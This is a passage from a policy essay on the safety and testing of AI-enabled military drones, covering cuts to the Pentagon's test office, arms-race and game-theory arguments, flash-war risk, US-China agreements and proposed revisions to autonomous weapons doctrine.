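Because these changes overlapped, nobody can say how much of the decline each one caused. The gains aren't permanent. A commission set up by Congress reported in 2020 that the less serious kinds of accident had become more frequent across American military aviation, that maintainers were overworked, and that pilots flew too little.

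### What drones lack

SUBSAFE and naval aviation both had time to learn because their designs changed slowly. A submarine serves for more than 30 years and keeps the same welds from month to month, while an AI-enabled drone may get new software every month. Naval aviators flew the same types of aircraft for hundreds of thousands of hours, long enough to measure a rate of 2 accidents per 100,000 hours, but an attack drone that blows up with its target flies in combat only once.

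When a drone explodes on the wrong truck, it destroys most of the evidence of what went wrong, including the images it used to select the target. Investigators have only what it transmitted or what another drone filmed, and if jamming had cut the link, they may have nothing. The Pentagon's accident categories don't help much, because they are based mainly on injuries and repair costs. A cheap drone that crashes in an empty field counts as a trivial accident, even if the same fault would have killed a family in a town.

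The people most at risk are different too. Submariners go to sea in the boat whose safety they vouch for, while drone operators are often far from the explosion. The civilians or soldiers whom a drone hits by mistake have no form for reporting it.

The difference in how openly accidents are investigated is not clear-cut. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy began releasing most of its Thresher records, which run to more than 4,000 pages, only in September 2020, after a lawsuit. SUBSAFE worked for decades without a public record because the engineers who needed the findings had them. With drones, even sharing findings among engineers is difficult. The drone boats that collided in July 2025 depended on several companies, each of which has commercial reasons not to disclose its faults.

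Drones have some advantages over submarines. An army can deliberately crash a hundred drones in tests, and it can send a correction to a whole drone fleet overnight. These advantages are useful only if someone knows what to correct.

### Signs that outsiders can check

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, and every armed force says it takes safety seriously. The following signs of safety culture are easier to verify, but each has a weaker substitute that people can mistake for it.

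| Sign | What to look for | Weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Other units and suppliers get reports of wrong attacks and near misses, and some reports lead to changes | A very low number of reported incidents |
| Independent testers | Testers don't answer to the weapon's buyer, and they publish bad results | Trials run by the manufacturer |
| Protected dissent | People who raised an alarm still have their careers | A hotline that nobody calls |
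| Power to ground a fleet | A named officer has stopped every drone with a given flaw, despite the cost | A stop button on each drone |
| Retesting after updates | Each software version has its own test record | A certificate for the first version |

The number of reports is easy to misread. It usually rises when a safety culture improves, because people start to report problems they used to hide. A unit with no reports may be very safe, or its members may be hiding problems.

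American practice is mixed. The Navy changed its drone boats' controls after one capsized its towboat in June 2025, and four sailors had given a blunt written warning after the mass idling the month before. Both are good signs, although the public learned most of the details from a newspaper and a book. The armed forces also ground aircraft after crashes, even though they lose the use of them. They stopped flying the V-22 Osprey for about three months after a crash off Japan killed eight people in November 2023, and flights of the YFQ-42A stopped for a time after its crash in April 2026. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons names no single official who can withdraw a faulty software version from every service. The directive does require retesting after updates, but it is hard to know whether anyone checks that the retesting is done.

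Federal law protects service members who report dangers to Congress or an inspector general. In September 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an overhaul of the inspector general system and promised to end anonymous complaints. He was talking about complaints of misconduct, but the announcement may also discourage service members from reporting dangerous software faults in drones.

Autonomous Warfare Command could help, because a single headquarters could run one reporting system and ground the whole fleet. According to Vincent, its planners also want the services to create career fields for robotics, which would give drone crews some of the long experience naval aviators have. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap drones in large numbers. It doesn't mention safety or testing, though it is only one sentence in a one-page memo.

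### The Pentagon's test office

The clearest change since 2025 has been in the independent oversight of weapons testing. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed when soldiers used them. The armed services run most tests themselves. The office reviews their plans, observes the tests and reports its own conclusions to the defense secretary and Congress.

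On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), says an internal review found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, Albon (2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield, was part of the motive.

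The cut was about half or about three quarters, depending on the baseline used. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a fall from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) counts only civilian posts. The office had 126 of these, 106 of them filled, before the order reduced them to 30.

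Some posts have since come back. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, shows 45 civilian posts in January 2026. The land warfare team had 19 posts before the cuts and has 5 now, while the cyber team is almost back to its old size. The list of weapons programmes that the testing office oversees shrank from 265 to 173 in a year, but that still leaves nearly four programmes for each civilian post, compared with about two before.

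Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Staff also reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, including the jamming that often disrupts drones. The office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track buying route, which its staff fear the services could use to avoid realistic tests.

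Those staff members had an interest in the answer because their own office was shrinking. Some programmes left the list because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them. GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes, and it reported a higher risk of hidden defects but did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with one. Former officials told Defense One that safety might not suffer, since the services still test. Others, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, accepted that weapons might arrive sooner but regretted the loss of independent oversight. The concern about independence seems sounder, because a service that has promised a drone by a certain date has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably, and there are now fewer outsiders to challenge that interpretation.

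The office has also become less open. By 31 July 2026 it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The letter's lead signatories were Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, both Democrats, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has posted copies of the reports in *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents*. The copies preserve old findings but can't replace the reports that the office might have published next. In November, experts made a similar complaint about the Pentagon's renamed AI office, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. They wanted it to share as much with the public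 as its predecessor had.

Congress has pushed back, so far with little effect. The defence law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the test office to do its job, and Warren argues in her letter that the department isn't complying. Lawmakers also wanted a report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of a spending law, and it was overdue in May 2026. A House committee's version of the 2027 bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require the office's deputy directors to be senior executives. The cuts abolished those posts, which had given the office roughly the standing of a two-star general in disputes with the services.

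### Is it too slow for war?

Hegseth argues that delays in supplying weapons also get people killed. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, meaning that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops get useful weapons sooner. Tracing metal back to its source makes sense for a submarine that carries more than a hundred people, but it would be absurd for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once.

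When a service skips a test, the risk can pass from the buyer to the soldier. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, write that American engineers worked out their first formal limits on acceptable nuclear risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. SUBSAFE dates from the same period. These examples show that rivalry needn't rule out high standards, but Cold War engineers had years to develop them, while a Ukrainian drone maker may have weeks.

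The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo is a better test of the objection, because its faults were discovered during a war. The Navy had hardly ever fired it with a live warhead before 1941. Submarine crews soon complained that it ran too deep and often failed to explode, but the bureau responsible for it blamed the crews. In June 1942, an admiral in Australia had torpedoes fired through a fishing net and measured the holes, which proved that they ran about ten feet too deep. Correcting the depth exposed a faulty magnetic detonator, and switching that off exposed a firing pin that jammed on a square hit. The Navy needed almost two years of war to fix all three faults. The tests took days, and most of the delay came from officials who wouldn't believe reports of problems.

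Honest reports also help engineers find flaws in drones sooner. As a rough illustration, suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a day, a flaw in new software makes one in 500 attack the wrong object, and engineers need three reports to see the pattern. If crews report every wrong attack, this takes a day and a half, but if they report only one in ten, it takes about 15 days, during which the drones make some 30 wrong attacks.

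An army in a hurry could therefore drop most of the certification and keep the reporting, the authority to stop and a quick test of each update. GAO, the US government's auditor, favours something similar. In December 2025, it made 13 recommendations to the Pentagon, including involving testers from the start, testing in short, repeated rounds and asking users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven and partly accepted five. According to the letter to Hegseth, it had acted on none of them by August 2026.

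## The argument that adversaries will be less careful

Even a quick test delays a weapon, and an enemy may skip it. Some officials and analysts therefore argue that careful armed forces will lose to careless ones. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

- Rivals will field weapons with less testing and less human control.
- Those weapons will be faster or more numerous.
- The military gain will exceed the cost of the accidents.
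- A careful military must therefore relax its standards.

In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, worried that competitors might "go to Terminators", the killer robots of the films, while American machines still only helped people decide. If the Terminators proved "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad", he asked, "how would we respond?" *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) calls this a security dilemma, in which one state tries to make itself safer but makes other states less safe, so they respond in kind.

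Scharre preferred that term to "arms race", mainly because spending on military AI was too low to count as one. Arms races usually involve military budgets that grow by more than 10 percent a year, and one estimate put US defence spending on AI research in 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. That evidence is out of date, since the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for 2027, according to CSIS.

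In the same paper, Bondar and Mande argue for moving faster because Russia learns from every engagement and "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They are right that caution isn't neutral, since an army that never uses autonomous weapons won't find out what goes wrong with them. But they don't conclude that the Pentagon should drop its standards. They want it to experiment in its own exercises, under conditions it controls, and to analyse every mission afterwards. An army that followed this advice could end up testing its weapons more than it does now.

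### How careful are Russia and China?

Most of the evidence that rivals will be less careful is about Russia. Bondar and Mande describe it as developing its V2U drone "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has", and it has kept deploying the drone despite civilian casualties. However, a government willing to kill Ukrainian civilians may still care whether its weapons work. An army could test a drone thoroughly and still set it to attack anything that looks like a propane tank. Deep inside Ukraine, nearly everyone a V2U can hit by mistake is Ukrainian, so its errors do Russia little harm. It would be more informative to know how freely Russian commanders let such drones search for targets near their own trenches, but there is hardly any public evidence about that.

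Submarines offer an older comparison. Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. In 2000, one of the Kursk's torpedoes exploded during an exercise, and all 118 men aboard died. Submarine accidents mostly kill the submarine's own crew, so this record is decent evidence that Russia tolerates more risk even to its own people. The Kursk was also one of Russia's most powerful submarines, and losing it in an exercise is a reason to doubt that tolerating more risk helps.

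China is harder to judge because its forces haven't fought a major war since 1979. Kania (2020), in a survey for the Brookings Institution, found that Chinese weapons advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" built on existing strengths in uncrewed systems and missiles, but warned that it is difficult to evaluate how sophisticated they are. Stokes (2024) told a commission of the US Congress that China sees AI playing a central role in its military power, but the Pentagon shares that ambition, so it isn't evidence of carelessness.

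Chinese writers have discussed the loss of human control for at least a decade. Some describe a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Scharre cites a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui, of an army command college in Nanjing. A commentary on China-US Focus, a site based in Hong Kong, warns that fast combat could exceed commanders' control or "seduce" them, turning an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain. The site has many foreign readers, so its contributors have some reason to sound responsible.

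Articles written for Chinese professionals are better evidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of them for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worried about poor data, weak testing and vulnerable networks. These experts evidently think that testing matters. But if they are right that it is weak, China may field poorly tested weapons without having chosen to.

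The Chinese high command has reasons to hand decisions to machines and reasons not to. Military newspapers have complained for years about officers' "five incapables", meaning that they can't judge a situation, grasp a superior's intentions, make a decision, deploy their troops or handle surprises. Generals who think this of their officers may prefer to let software decide. But the Communist Party insists on absolute control of the army, and leaders who worry about disloyal subordinates may not want unpredictable machines either. No public evidence shows which motive is stronger.

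Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. In a 2022 essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, a writer who had talked with retired Chinese military leaders reported that neither side trusts the other on the safety of military AI. Chinese officials could now point out that the Pentagon has cut its independent testing office by at least half, that Hegseth promised to "increase acquisition risk", and that American diplomats reject the words "human control". Washington can explain each of these, and Beijing can presumably explain its own conduct. If each government treats the other's behaviour as a reason to relax, both can become careless without intending to.

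In November 2026 the two governments appeared to settle part of the question. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

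These are very different promises. If "involved" means approving each attack, the wider one amounts to a strict in-the-loop rule. The narrower one would restrict very little, because people launch even fully autonomous drones, and a single strike isn't a major operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included the pledge. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China did say in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This counts slightly against the view that China rejects human control, but neither side had to give anything up to make the promise, so it is weak evidence of what either army will do.

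### What haste gains and what it costs

The claim that careless rivals will have faster weapons confuses human control with testing. Removing human approval makes weapons faster in battle and lets one person launch more of them, while skipping tests only makes them available sooner. An army can automate a weapon and still test it thoroughly, and it has more reason to because nobody will be there to catch the weapon's mistakes. A rival's speed might therefore justify letting machines make more decisions, but not skipping the tests that show how they will decide.

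Scharre fears a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each military cuts tests short to field new weapons before its rivals. His main example of cutting tests short is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 service members, one of four crashes during development that killed 30 people in all. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had been more important than doing all the testing they could.

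That deadline came from the Pentagon's budget, not from a foreign competitor. The case shows that armed forces will cut tests under pressure, but it is only indirect evidence that a rival would create the same pressure. It also gives little support for rushing, since the Pentagon grounded the aircraft for about 17 months after another fatal crash that December, which had a different cause.

Scharre doesn't think anyone decided that the V-22 was worth 30 lives. Nobody knew the risk, and organisations under pressure can also misjudge it. This is a problem for the premise that the gain will exceed the harm from accidents. Someone has to estimate that harm before comparing it with the gain, and an army that skips the tests gives up its best way of estimating it.

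The usual reply to fears of a race is that unreliable weapons hurt their owner, so armed forces have their own reasons to avoid them. Scharre accepts much of this. Commanders want weapons they can trust, and military equipment is often sturdier than its commercial equivalent. Ukraine badly needs drones, but its forces reportedly turned away the HX-2 after jamming repeatedly cut it off from its operators. Because of the Patriot shootings of 2003, the US Army lost much of the use of a weapon that had worked well against missiles.

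The reply is weakest for cheap drones that an army uses far from its own people. If a drone costs a few hundred dollars and its mistakes kill only foreigners, its owner barely suffers. The reply is strongest for weapons that operate among friendly troops, carry a crew or could start a war.

Delay also has disadvantages. Suppose an army can launch 100 drones a day in a 180-day campaign. If it sends them untested, 40 percent hit their targets. A month of testing would reveal faults and raise the hit rate to 55 percent.

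| Choice | Days 1 to 30 | Days 31 to 180 | Total hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once and never find the faults | 40% | 40% | 7,200 |
| Test for a month, then launch | No launches | 55% | 8,250 |
| Launch at once and fix the faults within a month | 40% | 55% | 9,450 |

Testing drones for a month before launch produces more hits than launching faulty ones at once if the campaign lasts more than 110 days, and fewer if it is shorter. The best form of the argument that armies lose chances to learn by waiting is that an army may learn as much from a month of combat as from a month of tests. If so, launching at once is best in a war of any length.

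Learning from combat requires engineers to find out why drones missed, and a drone lost behind the front gives them little evidence. The table also leaves out attacks on the wrong target, which testing would presumably reduce. An army at peace gets no hits or combat lessons from rushing drones into storage.

Bondar and Mande's own diagnosis of why the American military is slow gives little support to cutting tests. They blame grand concepts that headquarters push down to the troops, and services that each build their own version of the same software. Ukraine and Russia moved faster because they started with what front-line units needed. If the Pentagon skipped tests but kept its other habits, it would probably still be slow. Scharre's example is the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight but took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment.

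### A game of testing or rushing

A simple game shows when a careful state should copy a careless one. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to test a new weapon properly or rush it into service, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's. A higher number means a better overall result for that state, counting both military strength and accidents.

| | B tests | B rushes |
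|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by testing and 3 by rushing, so A should test. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing, so A should rush. The same holds for B, so each state should match the other. There are two stable outcomes, one in which both states test and one in which both rush, and both states prefer the first.

A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing gives A an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Rushing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Testing is better if *p* is more than one half. A state that is 60 percent confident that its rival will test should test too, and one that is only 40 percent confident should rush, even if the rival was going to test.

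Small changes to the numbers give very different advice:

| Version | Both test | Lone rusher | Lone tester | Both rush | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 each | 3 | 1 | 2 each | Match the other state |
| Rushing alone brings a big advantage | 4 each | 5 | 1 | 2 each | Always rush |
| Careless weapons hurt their owner | 4 each | 2 | 1 | 0 each | Always test |

If the lone rusher gets 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 2, when each would have got 4 if neither had rushed. Poison gas in the First World War is a plausible example. According to Scharre, German fears about French work on gas encouraged Germany to develop its own, and gas then increased the suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage.

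The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, also spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" at a summit on military AI in February 2026. He explained that governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves compared with adversaries (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Strictly speaking, this is a prisoner's dilemma only if a state gains by rushing while its rival takes time to test, which is disputed.

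If rushed weapons harm their owner enough, a state whose rival rushes gets a payoff of 1 by testing and 0 by rushing, so it should test even if it is certain that its rival won't. Proof that Russia or China is careless would therefore not be enough to justify relaxing US standards. Rushing would also have to leave the United States better off than testing against a careless rival, which depends on how well the rushed weapons work.

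The benefits of rushing and of testing can differ between states and between weapons. Rushing may always be the better choice for Russia when it launches V2Us at distant Ukrainian targets. An American commander whose missiles could hit American jets is probably much closer to a situation where testing is always better. A policy of matching rivals on every weapon would ignore that difference.

The game is crude because real armies can test some functions and rush others, they watch each other for years, and nobody knows the true payoffs.

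### Flash war

A flash war is a conflict that starts or escalates because automated weapons react to one another faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices steeply down before most of them recovered within about half an hour.

A flash war might begin near a disputed island, where a patrol drone mistakes a flare for a missile launch and attacks the boat that fired it. If both sides have programmed their software to answer any attack with twice as many drones, the first reply consists of two drones, the second of four, and the tenth of 1,024. If each reply takes 20 seconds, the tenth comes after three minutes and 20 seconds. The captain of the Vincennes misjudged a single aircraft when he had less than five minutes to judge it.

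Apart from the first mistake, all the software in this example works as its designers intended. CNAS (2021) warns more generally that even robust and secure AI systems could threaten international stability if they make combat too fast for humans to control, a prospect some Americans call "hyperwar". Since no army can test its systems against the enemy's software, requiring a person to approve each increase in force would do more to prevent a flash war than any amount of testing.

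No flash war has happened, and physical distance makes one less likely than a flash crash. A trade takes milliseconds, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to travel 10 kilometres. Few commanders will have 1,024 drones ready to launch. The danger is greater where forces are already close together or use very fast weapons. The 2022 essay from CNAS notes that US and Chinese nuclear command systems still required a human decision, while shipboard defence systems did not.

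Political leaders can also refuse to escalate a clash between machines. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

If "rushing" includes removing human approval, the risk of flash war lowers the payoff in the game when both states rush. In the original version, cutting that payoff from 2 to 0 makes testing the best choice whatever the rival does. But if the lone rusher's payoff is also raised to 5, each state wants to rush only if the other doesn't. That gives each state a dangerous incentive to convince its rival that it will rush no matter what.

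A state can reduce the risk without a treaty by letting its drones defend themselves but requiring a person to approve sending more drones. This can break a chain of automatic replies even if only one side does it. The state takes some risk, because the first attack may have been deliberate.

### What shared limits can do

If rushing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does, a promise not to rush is worthless unless somebody can detect and punish cheating. If each state does best by matching its rival, information alone can help, because a state will test its own weapons if it is confident enough that its rival is doing the same. Scharre recommends sharing such information, for example by being open about how a military tests its weapons and by spending visibly on test ranges, which a state planning to rush would be less likely to fund. He also advises governments to stop talking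 about an arms race, since such talk gives others a reason to hurry.

An **autonomous incidents agreement** would set rules for encounters between uncrewed systems. It would be modeled on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea, which required warships to keep clear of each other and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming their guns at the other side. Officers met every year to review complaints. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version for autonomous systems in 2021. The rules could, for example, require a drone boat to keep a fixed distance from foreign warships and show a signal when nobody is steering it.

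The great advantage of this approach is that a navy can see, without inspecting a boat's code, whether the boat keeps its distance. But a rival who knows that the boat always gives way can herd it out of an area. The rules would also be of little use once a war began.

The United States and China have taken a smaller step. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a communication channel for what the White House calls "SI incidents" and China's State Council calls "AI incidents". They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

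A call through this channel would come too late to stop the first few minutes of a clash, but it could prevent retaliation the next day. The caller would have to be convincing, because any attacker can say its drone malfunctioned. Handing over the drone's records would help, but might also reveal how the drone works. The other side also has to answer the call. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the American defense secretary.

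The two countries also lack a shared vocabulary. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* reports that experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on military AI since October 2019. But Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) found that American and Chinese participants in such talks had still not finished a joint glossary. The Chinese side had begun to define meaningful human control, a term the Americans don't use. This could matter in a crisis. If the two sides had to report incidents involving "autonomous weapons" and China applied the narrow definition it has used at the UN, it would have almost nothing to report.

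The clearest agreement between the United States and China covers nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposes extending this agreement to other nuclear powers and working out how to verify it, and notes that France and Britain have issued similar statements. Nuclear states are less willing to accept formal commitments. All of them voted against a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

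The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce voluntary declarations. Waldersee reports that 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed 20 principles on subjects such as human responsibility for weapons and robust testing. The United States, China and Russia are not among the 45 supporters now listed in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). More than 50 countries endorsed the 2023 declaration, including the United States and China. More than 60 endorsed the 2024 one, including the United States but not China.

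Support may have fallen partly because the text became more specific. A UN researcher who advised on the process told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, and delegates mentioned tension between Washington and its European allies. The most useful principle may be the one that encourages countries to share information about how they oversee military AI, because this could give a rival the confidence to keep testing. But it applies only "where consistent with national security", and many signatories are allies who had little reason to fear each other's weapons.

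The UN talks in Geneva are more ambitious but have so far achieved less than most participants wanted. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented negotiations on a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said that existing law already covers these weapons.

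The conference instead told a group of experts to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off choosing between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until they finish. The Swiss diplomat who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross committee regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Two years of drafting might narrow the disagreement over definitions, but the countries that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

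The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding treaty or are open to negotiating one. These states could write a treaty without the military powers, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced that they were leaving it. All five border Russia, and they said they might need mines to defend themselves against it.

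## Proposed changes to doctrine and policy

The United States can change how its own forces use autonomous weapons without a treaty. In 2026 the president, Congress, the Pentagon and outside researchers proposed changes. Some would bring the weapons into service sooner, and others would make their behaviour easier to predict. Few had taken effect by early December.

### Rewriting the directive in 90 days

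The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year after that. It argues that AI is changing quickly, that earlier administrations held back its adoption with "undue bureaucracy", and that rivals were using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum mentions human oversight only in this complaint about rivals, and it doesn't say whether the Pentagon should keep "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of the existing directive. The deadline passed without a public revision.

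The directive had gone more than ten years without a major revision before 2023, so a yearly review makes some sense. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated six months after officials write it. But a weapon that takes three years to develop would span three reviews of the directive, and its builders might learn at the last one that the rules had changed. Michael Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 version was written to adapt to new technology. His claim has some merit because the directive mostly regulates tests and approvals rather than particular kinds of software.

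A yearly review would be most useful if officials used it to study the past year's mistaken attacks and near misses, but the memorandum doesn't call for this. Its list of terms defines "AI incident response", yet its public text doesn't make anyone responsible for organising it.

The memorandum also requires all AI that it covers to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but their definitions are loose. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action "as needed". A crew that can watch a drone and call it off has this ability. The maker of a drone without a radio could also claim it, because engineers can find out where last week's drones exploded and correct the software for next week's. This gives them control over the fleet but not over any single attack, and it is unclear from the definition which kind of control the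 Pentagon needs.

Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, has the same problem, because engineers can do this only before launch. Robustness is more promising, since it covers performance outside the intended conditions, where recognition software tends to fail. However, the memorandum specifies only "a level of performance", with no minimum.

The memorandum allowed 90 days for the new directive but 120 days for standard methods of testing national security AI, so the Pentagon had to decide what must be proven about its weapons a month before the methods for proving it were due. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes that the memorandum treats speed and safety as "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". That can work during development, when testers try out one version of the software while engineers write the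 next, but whoever decides to field a weapon has to use results that already exist.

The same article predicts that the update may relax the rules for less risky weapons while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", although the directive contains no such requirements.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the hurry on military grounds. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how the new directive would stop autonomous weapons, or software that recommends targets, from causing friendly fire. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied the risk of enemies deliberately provoking such incidents.

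His second question is about how American forces reach a war. They often fly from bases in allied countries and through allied airspace, and the host government can withdraw its permission. An enemy that learned which shapes an American drone attacks could put a decoy beside a village in the host country. If the drone then killed villagers, the host might close the base without the enemy having shot down any aircraft. Testers who have less time with a drone will find fewer of the decoys that fool it.

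Gallego also asked how often the Pentagon briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its autonomous warfare group has staff who work on preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June but hadn't received any when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

His letter warns of the harm a weaker directive could cause, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to weaken it. Horowitz is less worried, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable when a failure would kill Americans or lead to the loss of one of their bases, provided commanders recognise the danger in advance.

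### What should count as an autonomous weapon?

Early in the war with Iran, according to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS doesn't say that an autonomous weapon fired or that AI caused the error. But software that recommends targets could pass on a similar error, and a rule that applied only to the missile wouldn't prevent the strike, because the missile would be working correctly when it hit the wrong building.

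To cover such software, Bondar and Mande's proposal for CSIS calls on the Pentagon to treat the programs that combine sensor feeds, select targets and decide when to strike as a weapon system in their own right, regardless of what delivers the explosive. If the Pentagon wrote that definition into the current directive, it would have to test the software against an adaptive enemy, train its users, and check it again after updates.

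This proposal is too broad. A change to any source that feeds Ukraine's Delta system can affect which targets soldiers see. If three senior officials had to approve each change, the software would be out of date by the time they did. Read broadly, the proposal might even cover weather forecasts, since commanders use them to decide when to strike.

The House Armed Services Committee has suggested a less demanding way to cover the same programs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the committee's bill would require guidelines for AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including choosing targets and matching weapons to them. The software would be subject to rules without being legally classified as a weapon, and the Pentagon could still update it quickly. But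 the Pentagon could loosen its own guidelines more easily than a review required by statute.

Noah Tan, writing for Just Security, wants a narrower change. He complains that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means, but he would update the Pentagon's definitions, not replace them. The obvious places to start are the two gaps he identifies: how tightly an operator must define a group of targets and how to classify AI agents that propose attacks. Updating the definitions would be quicker than replacing them, and weapons already approved would keep their status. It would also preserve a framework that focuses mostly on the weapon and much less on the software that sends it a target.

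*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, calls the directive necessary but says its "scope and depth is insufficient" given recent progress in AI. It points out that AI can already combine data, rank threats and carry out parts of a mission by itself. One modest response would be a common lexicon, an agreed list of terms for all the services and their suppliers, though this wouldn't require any testing. It would stop a contractor from calling a drone "semi-autonomous" because of how it flies while a lawyer uses the word for how it selects targets.

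Suppose an AI agent in a command centre proposes twelve trucks as targets, an officer approves the whole list in a minute, and guided missiles destroy the trucks. Under the CSIS definition, the agent would be part of a weapon system. Under Tan's update, it might or might not be, depending on how the Pentagon classified such agents. A lexicon would give it an agreed name. None of these definitions alone settles whether the officer selected the trucks or only accepted the agent's selection.

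A better standard might be whether the officer had enough time and another way to check the list, such as live video of each truck. If not, the software effectively chose the targets, and the Pentagon should test it as thoroughly as a weapon that selects its own targets.

### Who starts an attack

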